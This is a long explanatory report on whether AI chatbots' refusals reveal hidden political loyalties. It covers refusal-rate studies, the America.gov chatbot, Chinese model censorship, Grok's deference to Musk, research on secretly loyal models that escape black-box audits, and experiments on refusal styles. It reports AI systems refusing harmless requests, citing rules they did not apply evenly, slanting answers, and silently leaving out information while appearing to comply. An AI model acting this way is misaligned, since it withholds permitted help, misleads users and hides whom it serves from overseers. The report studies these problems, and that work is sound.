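Some models showed no gap at all. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive group | Restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
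| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Chinese law can't be the whole explanation, because American models show gaps as large as DeepSeek's. Google's two models also behave so differently that a single company-wide rule seems unlikely.

The division into restrictive and permissive places doesn't fit every case either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the rest of the permissive group. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer criticising President Erdogan of Turkey. Perhaps the models learned to be cautious about particular disputes and monarchs rather than about restrictive laws in general.

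Some refusals cited policies that apparently did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising Erdogan, and in one refusal wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It also refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, but made all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi on the grounds that it didn't produce material attacking world leaders, but produced all five about Trump.

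These refusals are uneven in the strict sense, because the stated rule covers every leader. Gemini 3 Pro gave a different kind of reason for declining to criticise the king of Thailand: that country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Treating King Charles differently would be consistent with that rule. Someone could still object to applying Thai law to requests the researchers sent from Australia, but they would be objecting to the rule itself.

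Someone who asks only for a flyer about Xi will probably believe the stated policy. If she later sees a flyer about Trump from the same model, she may well suspect that it is protecting Xi. But the Trump flyer shows only that the stated reason was wrong, not what the real reason was.

The study clearly states that it can't identify causes. The models may have learned from their training data to associate certain countries with danger, or developers may have trained them to avoid risky subjects. Someone may have deliberately restricted criticism of particular governments. Any of these could produce the same percentages, which is partly why the Oversight Board wants developers to disclose government requests.

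Refusing the flyer request may also have an innocent explanation. The request begins by mentioning a protest in the country concerned but doesn't give the user's location. A model might refuse because a user in Bangkok could be arrested for the flyer. That would be a mistake if the user were in Australia, but it wouldn't mean the model was serving the king's interests.

The results also don't exactly match what people see in an app. The researchers reached the models through cloud services, switched off the optional safety filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. They wrote their prompts only in English, and they warn that the results may not apply to other versions of the models.

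### Refusals that change over time

The Oversight Board measured refusals at only one point in time, so it couldn't tell whether they were rising or falling. The AI Watchman audit by Dai and colleagues repeats its requests about every two weeks. They started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles and sorted them into 52 categories. Because the wording of each article never changes, any change in the responses must come from the system or from chance.

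Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates for related topics stayed fairly stable. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards.

Dai and colleagues note that the Gaza ceasefire negotiations were in the news during the first increase. Around the time of the second, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits over abortion medication. The researchers suggest that OpenAI might have been responding to outside pressure, but present this as speculation. The timing is weak evidence because there is nearly always some news about Israel or abortion.

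The percentages are also based on few articles. GPT-5's increase to 20% came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its refusals mentioned dangerous procedural details and medical dosages, which are at least relevant to those articles. Each topic had about ten articles, so refusals for Israel rose from roughly two articles to six. That difference is about two standard errors, and Israel was one topic among hundreds. If each of 52 categories had a 5% chance of showing a striking change by accident, there would be about a 93% chance of seeing at least one.

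When the researchers sent "Abortion" to GPT-4.1 another 100 times, it openly refused 88 times and avoided repeating the article in the other 12. Its 75 refusals in 100 tries of "Anti-abortion movements", mentioned earlier, are better evidence of a change, because it had not refused that article in the regular rounds. If the chance of refusal had been 75% all along, GPT-4.1 would have gone two earlier rounds without refusing the article only about 6% of the time, and three rounds less than 2% of the time. This supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals had probably increased, although nobody had run the same 100 tries earlier for comparison.

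Consistency also varied between systems in the audit. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the articles (5.6%) in some rounds and refused them in others. DeepSeek's model did this with only seven articles in English and three in Chinese, although it refused about 2.5% of the articles in a typical round. It therefore refused nearly the same articles every time, as would be expected from a fixed rule or very stable trained behavior. GPT-4.1's refusals look more like borderline judgements, with some changes over time.

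Telling a real change from chance requires repeating each request many times in every round. Dai and colleagues estimate that monitoring the three models weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, and that this repetition could multiply the cost by a hundred.

### The America.gov chatbot

In the Alexa case, people suspected a company of helping the Democrats, and two years later a government chatbot raised the opposite suspicion. The Trump administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. The site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and on its first day its answers contradicted several of the president's claims.

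News reports often describe the chatbot as going silent the day after its launch, but it started refusing sooner and less consistently than that:

- On Tuesday, launch day, it first answered questions about the 2020 election. It began refusing them as "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. It also refused to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.
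- Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes a similar pattern for a question about grocery prices. The chatbot answered it on Tuesday morning and refused it that afternoon, and by evening it was answering such questions again.
- At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, it refused to tell an Axios reporter who won in 2020. A colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the reporter's article appeared that afternoon, she was getting answers too, as Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, recounts.

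The refusals therefore varied by subject, over time and between users asking at about the same time. They also fitted the chatbot's stated rule badly. The chatbot told Lotz that it answered questions about official information but gave no "political commentary, including election results". The result of a presidential election is official information, and stating it isn't commentary.

Many people inferred that the administration had intervened. Legum wrote that the chatbot had been "censored". The headline on Weissert's article says the White House made it stop answering, but the article itself says only that the site began modifying its answers. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said that the site would "continue to be updated", which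 neither confirms nor denies an intervention.

The reporters established that the chatbot refused questions it had answered hours earlier and gave different users different responses, but they did not establish who or what caused this. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz several possible innocent explanations. The questions might be close to the limit of what the models treat as too political, so that whether they answer is random. Gemini and Grok might also handle such questions differently. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user might see an old answer and another a new one.

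Chance alone doesn't explain the timing well. If the chatbot had been refusing half of these questions from the start, the probability of it answering all ten of ten tries on the first morning would have been about one in a thousand. Several news outlets got straight answers before the refusals began, but nobody can calculate the actual probability without knowing how many times people tried. Stored answers could explain why users saw different responses after a change, but not why the chatbot began refusing.

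A deliberate change fits the timing better. The administration controlled the site and had an obvious motive, and the refusals began within hours of the embarrassing answers. But the answers soon came back, disappeared again for some users and then returned. The Straits Times reported that on Wednesday the chatbot was still contradicting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. That is odd if the aim was to protect the president, though officials might well have produced this pattern by adjusting a crude rule several times. People therefore had good reason to suspect a deliberate change, but not enough evidence to state it as fact.

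Even if officials did change the instructions, they may have told the chatbot to avoid politics in general rather than to protect Trump. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the inconsistency could be due to chance, but that the site's restrictions could also be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wants. The reporters' questions don't easily distinguish a general ban from a partisan one, because most had answers that would embarrass Trump.

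A paired test that added questions about other politicians could have distinguished a general ban on politics from a rule protecting Trump. A tester could have asked who won the 2012 and 2020 presidential elections, and whether Bill Clinton was impeached and whether Trump was, sending each question many times within the same hour. A general ban would have blocked all four questions at similar rates, while a rule protecting Trump would have blocked mainly the two about him.

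## Loyalty, and why refusals are a poor guide to it

A paired test could have shown whether the America.gov chatbot was protecting Trump from awkward questions, but not whom it favored on other matters, which is usually what people want to know when they distrust a system.

A system's loyalty, which here means behaviour and implies no feelings, is whose instructions or interests it serves when the user, the operator, the developer and the state want different things. For example, a user might ask a travel agency's chatbot for the cheapest way to get from Lyon to Naples. The reply shows whose interests the chatbot puts first only if a rival sells the cheapest ticket. If the agency sells it, the agency and the user want the same answer. Most conversations don't involve such a conflict, so a chatbot can be helpful for months without giving its users any evidence of its loyalty.

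Loyalty can also vary by subject. The travel chatbot might put the agency first on prices and the user first on safety warnings.

### Declared, undisclosed and unintended

Some priorities are public. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above an operator's instructions, and the operator's above the user's. A user may dislike that order, but she can look it up. The travel chatbot would have an undisclosed priority if its system prompt instructed it to leave out rival companies and nobody told the users. The agency could disclose that priority by writing "We only search our own tickets" above the chat window.

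A system can also favour somebody without anyone intending it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The investments cost money at first and paid off later. When a model reported to a supervisor, such as the chief executive, its recommendations tilted towards that person's private interests, although nobody had told it to favour them.

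Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had a more conspicuous leaning. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that it frequently looked up Musk's positions before responding, for example when asked "Should we colonize Mars?" According to xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's view.

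The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) supports part of this account. xAI soon changed the system prompt to tell Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements, and said the underlying model still needed fixing. This explanation comes from xAI itself, but it is plausible because Grok 4 showed users its searches as it worked, and a company that wanted to hide its owner's influence would be unlikely to have left them visible.

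Whether anyone intended a leaning matters for deciding whom to blame and what the company might do next, but it matters less to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. Someone who said in July 2025 that Grok deferred to Musk was right about its behaviour, even if she was wrong about the cause.

### Two cases in which suspicion was right

The best-documented case of models serving a state is Chinese censorship. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

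Differences in training data, technical quality or customers' tastes might also produce such a gap, so Pan and Xu checked for them. They asked the questions again in English and found that language mattered much less than the country where the developer was based. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions and found a considerably smaller gap, although poor technology should have caused trouble on those questions too.

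ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models whose tested version came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that the rules cause refusals, but ChatGLM came from an academic group, which might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove what caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a method closer to a paired test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. They gave these requests to four Chinese and four American models.

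| Refusals of the same requests, in English | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 28.5% |
| American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

Across all the settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 42% of requests to criticise one without organising anybody, so their refusals did not simply favour the government. A tester who compared only praise with criticism would have missed much of this pattern. Earlier research found something similar on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

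Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests in particular or just refuse more of everything. They compared harmful political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and the result was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests, but randomly relabelling the models' origins produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out two permissive American models eliminated the extra 18 points. The evidence from changing only the place is much stronger.

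People who suspect these models of political censorship also have evidence besides refusals. China's published rules require companies to screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Pan and Xu cite the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which describes companies improving their ability to block politically sensitive material.

In the other case, users found the instruction itself. In February 2025, they noticed that Grok's system prompt included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was never involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He called the change "obviously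 not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

Users who suspected that Grok was shielding Musk were right while the instruction was in place, whoever wrote it. The only evidence on whether Musk wanted it there is xAI's word. The instruction was not completely hidden, since xAI let users read the prompt, but someone who just asked Grok a question would not have known about it.

Refusals did little to expose the instruction. A chatbot that ignores certain sources can still give a fluent answer that leaves out the unwelcome evidence. If xAI had kept its prompt private, users would have had to notice the missing evidence to detect the instruction.

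xAI promised more openness after a second unauthorised change in May 2025. That change, as The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) recounts, came to light when Grok raised the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process, and that it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change. The published record turned out to be incomplete. In July, xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt for a series of antisemitic posts by Grok, and Willison could not find that line in the history of prompts the company had published.

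### Slanted answers without refusals

A system that favours somebody can answer every question and slant the content, so it doesn't need to refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how badly refusals can mislead someone looking for censorship. Frank's team asked four small models politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and human reviewers classified 32 answers from each model. An answer could belong to more than one category.

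| Model | Refused | Accurate | Chinese Communist Party propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 34% | 9% |

Someone who counted refusals would have picked out GLM-4 as the censored model, when it was by far the most truthful of the four. She would have had no complaint about Qwen, which almost always repeated the party's position. (Microsoft's model mostly evaded the questions.)

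Frank also compared successive versions of Qwen on 16 questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, although one of them gave two short, scripted replies that read much like refusals. An AI judge rated how closely the answers followed the party line, from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda. The average rose from 4.83 to 5.00. On matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, the models scored about 1.

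Frank concludes that slanted answers have replaced refusals as Qwen's main form of censorship. The small increase in slant means little, because the slant was already close to the maximum when Qwen3 was refusing a quarter of the questions, and a single AI judge can measure it only roughly. The important result for users is that the slant remained after the refusals disappeared, a change that a test counting only refusals would have recorded as an improvement.

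Pan and Xu's results are similarly mixed. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 22% of DeepSeek's. BaiChuan's rate is within the range for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. An answer like this could mislead a user who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal.

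Withholding by Chinese models is harder to notice when the question is in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of these models' political answers were deflections, such as directing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. The people most affected by Chinese censorship are therefore more likely to get an answer that doesn't look like a refusal.

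American models can also lean towards Beijing without refusing. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a study in *Nature* of how Chinese state media affects models trained on it. The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the state. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's.

Researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% of the time for Claude Opus. GPT-4o was also one of the models that refused no questions in Pan and Xu's study, so its users could not have detected this slant by watching for refusals.

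Osmonbekov notes that there is no sign Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies. The state wrote its propaganda for human readers, and developers collected it along with other text from the web. The leaning also appears common, since *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of bias from Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated.

### Refusals without loyalty

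Odd refusals are also common in systems that probably don't serve anyone in particular. The American models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 23% of requests about China and almost none of the same requests about other places. The models had probably learned to treat Chinese politics as a risky topic, which would also fit the Oversight Board's results for countries that restrict speech. Users who took the refusals as a sign of loyalty would have to conclude that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all working for the Chinese government.

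Amazon's Nova is a stranger example. Frank screened 46 models from many companies to see whether they treated questions sensitive to the Chinese government differently from matched questions about the West. Nova had a gap of 38 percentage points, larger than the gap for several Chinese models and the only large one among Western models. Frank suggests that Nova's training data might be responsible.

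Some refusals have more mundane causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* notes that its count of refusals to discuss politicians included replies in which the model said it didn't know the person. Even in a censored system, a refusal may be an accident. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suspect that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal, which presumably no official intended.

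### Secret loyalties

Researchers have begun to study a more serious possibility, that someone could secretly make an AI system serve them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might use such systems to help it seize power.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

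The added condition changes which systems count as secretly loyal. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which matches the reports about Grok 4. If xAI's explanation is true, nobody intended this behaviour, so it would not be a secret loyalty under the stricter definition. A travel agency's undisclosed rule about rival tickets would qualify under either definition, though it is much less serious than a coup.

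Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to handle loyalties that a company writes down, because customers can object or leave. Secret loyalties escape that pressure. According to the paper, people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and black-box audits, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, fail to detect them. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that any company or government has hidden a loyalty in a product.

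In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a broad political slant the least worrying form of tampering, because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. This fits Frank's results as long as evaluators read the answers instead of just counting refusals. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that works towards somebody's goals on its own initiative in many different situations. They judged that existing models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might develop them in the near future. Models have improved quickly, so that judgment could soon be out of date.

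Anyone who built a secretly loyal system would want to avoid attention, and odd refusals attract it. So the most dangerous systems might be among the most agreeable to use. But agreeableness is not grounds for suspicion, since nearly all innocent systems are agreeable too.

### What accurate public belief would look like

Refusals can badly mislead people about whether an AI system is secretly loyal to someone. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and five of them have hidden instructions that favour somebody. Users notice refusals they can't explain in one of those five. They also notice them in 19 of the other 95, because of crude filters or accidents of training.

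If five of 100 systems are steered, and 20% of both the steered and the innocent systems refuse oddly, people who read odd refusals as disloyalty will distrust 20 systems and be right about one. They will also trust four of the five steered systems. Picking 20 systems at random would, on average, work equally well.

Refusals become informative if the numbers change:

| Situation | Steered systems that refuse oddly | Innocent systems that refuse oddly | Chance that an odd refuser is steered |
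|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| Developers fix most accidental refusals | 1 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| Hidden instructions usually cause refusals | 4 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 4 in 23 (17%) |
| Both changes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 95 | 4 in 6 (67%) |

Fixing accidental refusals makes accusations more reliable, but it doesn't help find the four steered systems that answer without refusing. If hidden instructions usually cause refusals but accidental refusals remain common, people will find most of the steered systems but also accuse many innocent ones. They can avoid both mistakes only when steered systems usually refuse and innocent systems rarely do.

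Questions about Chinese politics came fairly close to that in the study by Pan and Xu. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and no foreign model refused more than 2.8%, so DeepSeek was at least 12 times as likely to refuse as any foreign model. Many Chinese models are subject to the same rules, so the starting probability is much higher than 5%. But refusals may not remain such a good guide, because if people learn to recognise censorship by them, a censor has a reason to prefer slanted answers. The newer Qwen models already behave as if someone had made that choice.

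The example also shows why counting mistakes is a poor way to judge public belief. People who distrust every odd refuser misjudge 23 of the 100 systems, because they wrongly distrust 19 innocent ones and wrongly trust four steered ones. People who trust every system misjudge only five, but those five are the steered systems, which are the ones that matter. For public belief to be accurate, people must distrust steered systems more than innocent ones, on the subjects where the steering occurs, and with a confidence that fits the evidence.

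One rough measure of how well people tell steered systems from innocent ones is the share who distrust the steered systems minus the share who distrust the innocent ones. The difference is zero if everybody trusts every system or everybody distrusts every system. Suppose that 60% of people distrust each system, steered or not, and that developers then find a friendlier way to refuse. If distrust falls to 30% for every system, people will be calmer but no better at telling the systems apart. If it falls to 30% only for the innocent ones, the difference rises from zero to 30 points.

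## Explaining and deflecting: what the experiments show

In several experiments, people rated different ways a chatbot can refuse a request. The results agree on many points. People dislike bare refusals, they dislike moral refusals more than admissions of inability, and they prefer almost any answer to none. However, hardly any of the researchers asked whether people suspected concealment. This is a serious gap because, among the replies that withheld something, people gave the best ratings to one that didn't admit to withholding anything.

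### Bare refusals and moral ones

Much of this work builds on *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about a model's technical limits and one about policies that restrict it. Do and Geyer (2025) summarise the styles in *Hide or Highlight*. The baseline denial just says that the model can't help. The factual style adds a reason, the opinionated style stresses that the request is inappropriate, and the diverting style offers to discuss something related instead. Participants found the baseline denial the most frustrating and rated it lowest for usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. They generally liked the diverting style.

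The diverting denial is an open refusal followed by an offer, since it states that the model can't give specifics before suggesting another subject. The result therefore doesn't support deflection, in which a chatbot would suggest another subject without admitting that it can't give specifics.

Survey ratings may not match what people choose when they want an answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied such choices using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any request, see replies from two models side by side, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the replies in 49,938 of these comparisons.

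| Type of reply | Contests won | Contests won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical warning, then an attempt to help | 38% | 27% |
| Statement of technical limits, then an attempt to help | 30% | 25% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Even normal answers win only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their contests end in ties. Pasch estimated that, after allowing for the models involved and reply length, refusing on ethical grounds lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for refusing on technical grounds.

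People may resent being judged by a machine, but many of the refusals were also hard to justify. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. They did best when the request involved hate speech or something illegal, winning 15% to 17% of the time. As Pasch acknowledges, a vote doesn't reveal why someone cast it. The labels also depend partly on interpretation, since a bare "I cannot help with that request" counted as an ethical refusal if it answered a question about hacking.

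These votes give developers a bad incentive. A model that says it is unable to answer wins twice as often as one that cites a principle, and voters can't check whether the inability is real. Models mostly give the two kinds of refusal to different requests (the current price of gold, for example, versus a recipe for a drug), so claiming inability instead of citing a principle might not win more votes. Still, training models on these votes would, if anything, push them towards feigning inability.

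Replies that raised an ethical concern and then tried to help won 27% of their contests against normal answers, compared with 4% for refusals. People seem to object mainly to the missing help, not to the mention of a limit. Some of these replies withheld nothing, though. In one of Pasch's examples, the model says it doesn't encourage gambling and then gives the betting formulas anyway.

### The omission that people rated as transparent

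Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a reply that withholds information without saying so. They gave 480 people in the United States eight harmless-sounding questions each to put to a chatbot, such as how vaccines work or how to make fire without matches. Participants imagined a motive for each question. For example, the person asking about fire was either a camper learning survival skills or a criminal who might need to destroy evidence.

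Four of the eight questions got a full answer. The other four got one reply of each of these types, all written in advance with GPT-4o:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirection, which declined and offered related information, much like the diverting style;
- partial compliance, which gave a deliberately vague or incomplete answer with no hint of a refusal.

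Zheng and colleagues describe the last of these as creating "an illusion of compliance", so it is the silent kind of partial compliance, and evasive. Participants rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. These are the averages implied by the published estimates:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | How transparent it seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
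| Silent partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, while silent partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, about 59% less. Explaining a refusal made it seem far more transparent but raised satisfaction by less than a point, a much smaller improvement than partial compliance gave.

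The last column, the most important here, shows ratings of how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. A reply that concealed its own omissions scored about as well as one that openly refused and gave a reason. A developer who used this rating to measure openness would conclude that hiding an omission is at least as open as explaining a refusal.

Participants noticed that they were getting less. When rating how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they scored silent partial compliance 1.34 points lower than a full answer, and a direct refusal 4.18 points lower. But a vague answer could come from a weak model as easily as from a rule restricting its answers, and nobody asked participants which explanation they believed.

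Transparency ratings also varied with the imagined motive. Participants who imagined an innocent motive rated silent partial compliance about 0.55 points higher for transparency than an explained refusal, while those who imagined a malicious motive rated it about 0.22 points lower. One possible reason is that someone imagining a crime can guess why a chatbot would hold back, and so recognises a vague answer as a refusal. Someone with an ordinary question has no such clue and may not notice that anything was left out. This explanation is speculative, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

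Other results from the same experiment suggest that people judge a reply largely by whether it gave them what they wanted. Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each reply was. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in those ratings, while the motive explained 0.04%. People preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone who planned to misuse it. Satisfaction probably affects transparency ratings too, but it can't fully explain them, because explained refusals scored poorly on satisfaction and fairly well on transparency.

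### What models do, and what their training rewards

Zheng and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on their own 45 questions and 440 others that sounded harmful but had innocent explanations. Silent partial compliance was less common than the other ways of refusing. OpenAI's GPT-4 models most often refused directly, while Claude tended to redirect.

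Zheng and colleagues also looked at six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. Reward models score a model's answers during training so that it learns to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The six often ranked silent partial compliance lowest of the ways to refuse. When the request came with a malicious motive, several ranked direct refusal above everything else. The researchers see this as a conflict between training and what users want, and recommend partial compliance as a guide for design.

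That conflict may have helped keep users' beliefs accurate. If the reward models had agreed with the participants, they would have trained chatbots to leave things out without saying so. The finding about how models behave is probably out of date, because all nine models came before GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a safe-completion method that rewards general answers over flat refusals.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test a general answer that includes a sentence about what it leaves out, so their results can't show whether people liked partial compliance because it gave them some information or because it spared them a refusal. The first explanation seems more likely to account for most of the effect, since warnings in Chatbot Arena hurt models' results relatively little. If so, a developer could admit the omission and keep most of the benefit of partial compliance.

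### Cutting text openly and cutting it quietly

Do and Geyer came closer to comparing open and silent omissions. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine that they were journalists using an AI system to write about people they had never heard of. Each participant read four biographies by ChatGPT, in which human checkers had found about 43% of the statements to be false. Five groups saw the same biographies in different forms:

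| What readers saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgements about a further statement |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts cut and marked "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts quietly made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

The last version changed a claim that someone moved to Paris in 1950 to say that he moved to another country in the 1950s, without showing readers that anything had changed. In the version above it, readers could see every cut. They trusted both versions exactly the same amount.

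With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of up to roughly 0.3 points in either direction. The trust score averaged six questions about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, so it partly covered motives, but only the average is available. Readers rated the openly cut text as slightly less complete than the vague one (3.07 against 3.43), but this gap could be due to chance.

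Do and Geyer based the mark on interviews with six people, in which they offered several designs. Most wanted something short and unobtrusive, but they did want to know that text was missing. One said that the remaining sentences might otherwise not fit together.

This is one of the few experiments in which higher trust was clearly deserved. The edited texts were more accurate, and their readers were better at judging whether a further statement about the person was true, though this difference was statistically reliable only when compared with the group that saw the false parts highlighted. A chatbot that cut true statements to protect a politician might earn the same trust without deserving it. Do and Geyer warn that their findings don't apply to flawed or biased systems.

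The result also seems to conflict with the Flight 800 experiments, where black bars made official documents less reassuring. The subject may explain the difference, because readers of an obscure person's biography had no reason to think anyone was protecting him. If so, marking an omission does little harm on most subjects.

### Reasons that stop working

Explanations are the usual remedy for bad refusals, and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that they help somewhat, but each participant saw only one refusal of each type. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of repeated refusals. Their 599 participants, all in the United States, each read 18 questions with replies from an AI system. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw two or four, with or without a reason, mixed with equal numbers of true and deliberately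 false answers.

Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5 when there were two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically reliable, so a reason helped less when refusals were more frequent.

The cause is less clear. People may conclude that a system that keeps refusing is no good, whatever it says. Or they may have grown tired of hearing the same reasons, since the experiment used only two: that the system hadn't found enough relevant information, and that it had found conflicting information. Participants with two refusals saw each reason once, while those with four saw each reason twice. If repetition was the problem, more specific reasons might keep working for longer. The votes in Chatbot Arena fit this idea, since ethical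 refusals did better when they were longer and closer in content to the user's request. But people tend to prefer longer replies in general, so it is hard to say how much the reasons themselves contributed.

The benefit of giving a reason persisted on some measures. At the end of the session, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they found refusals by AI systems frustrating or saw them as a sign of failure. People who had received reasons were less negative, and the number of refusals made no reliable difference. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

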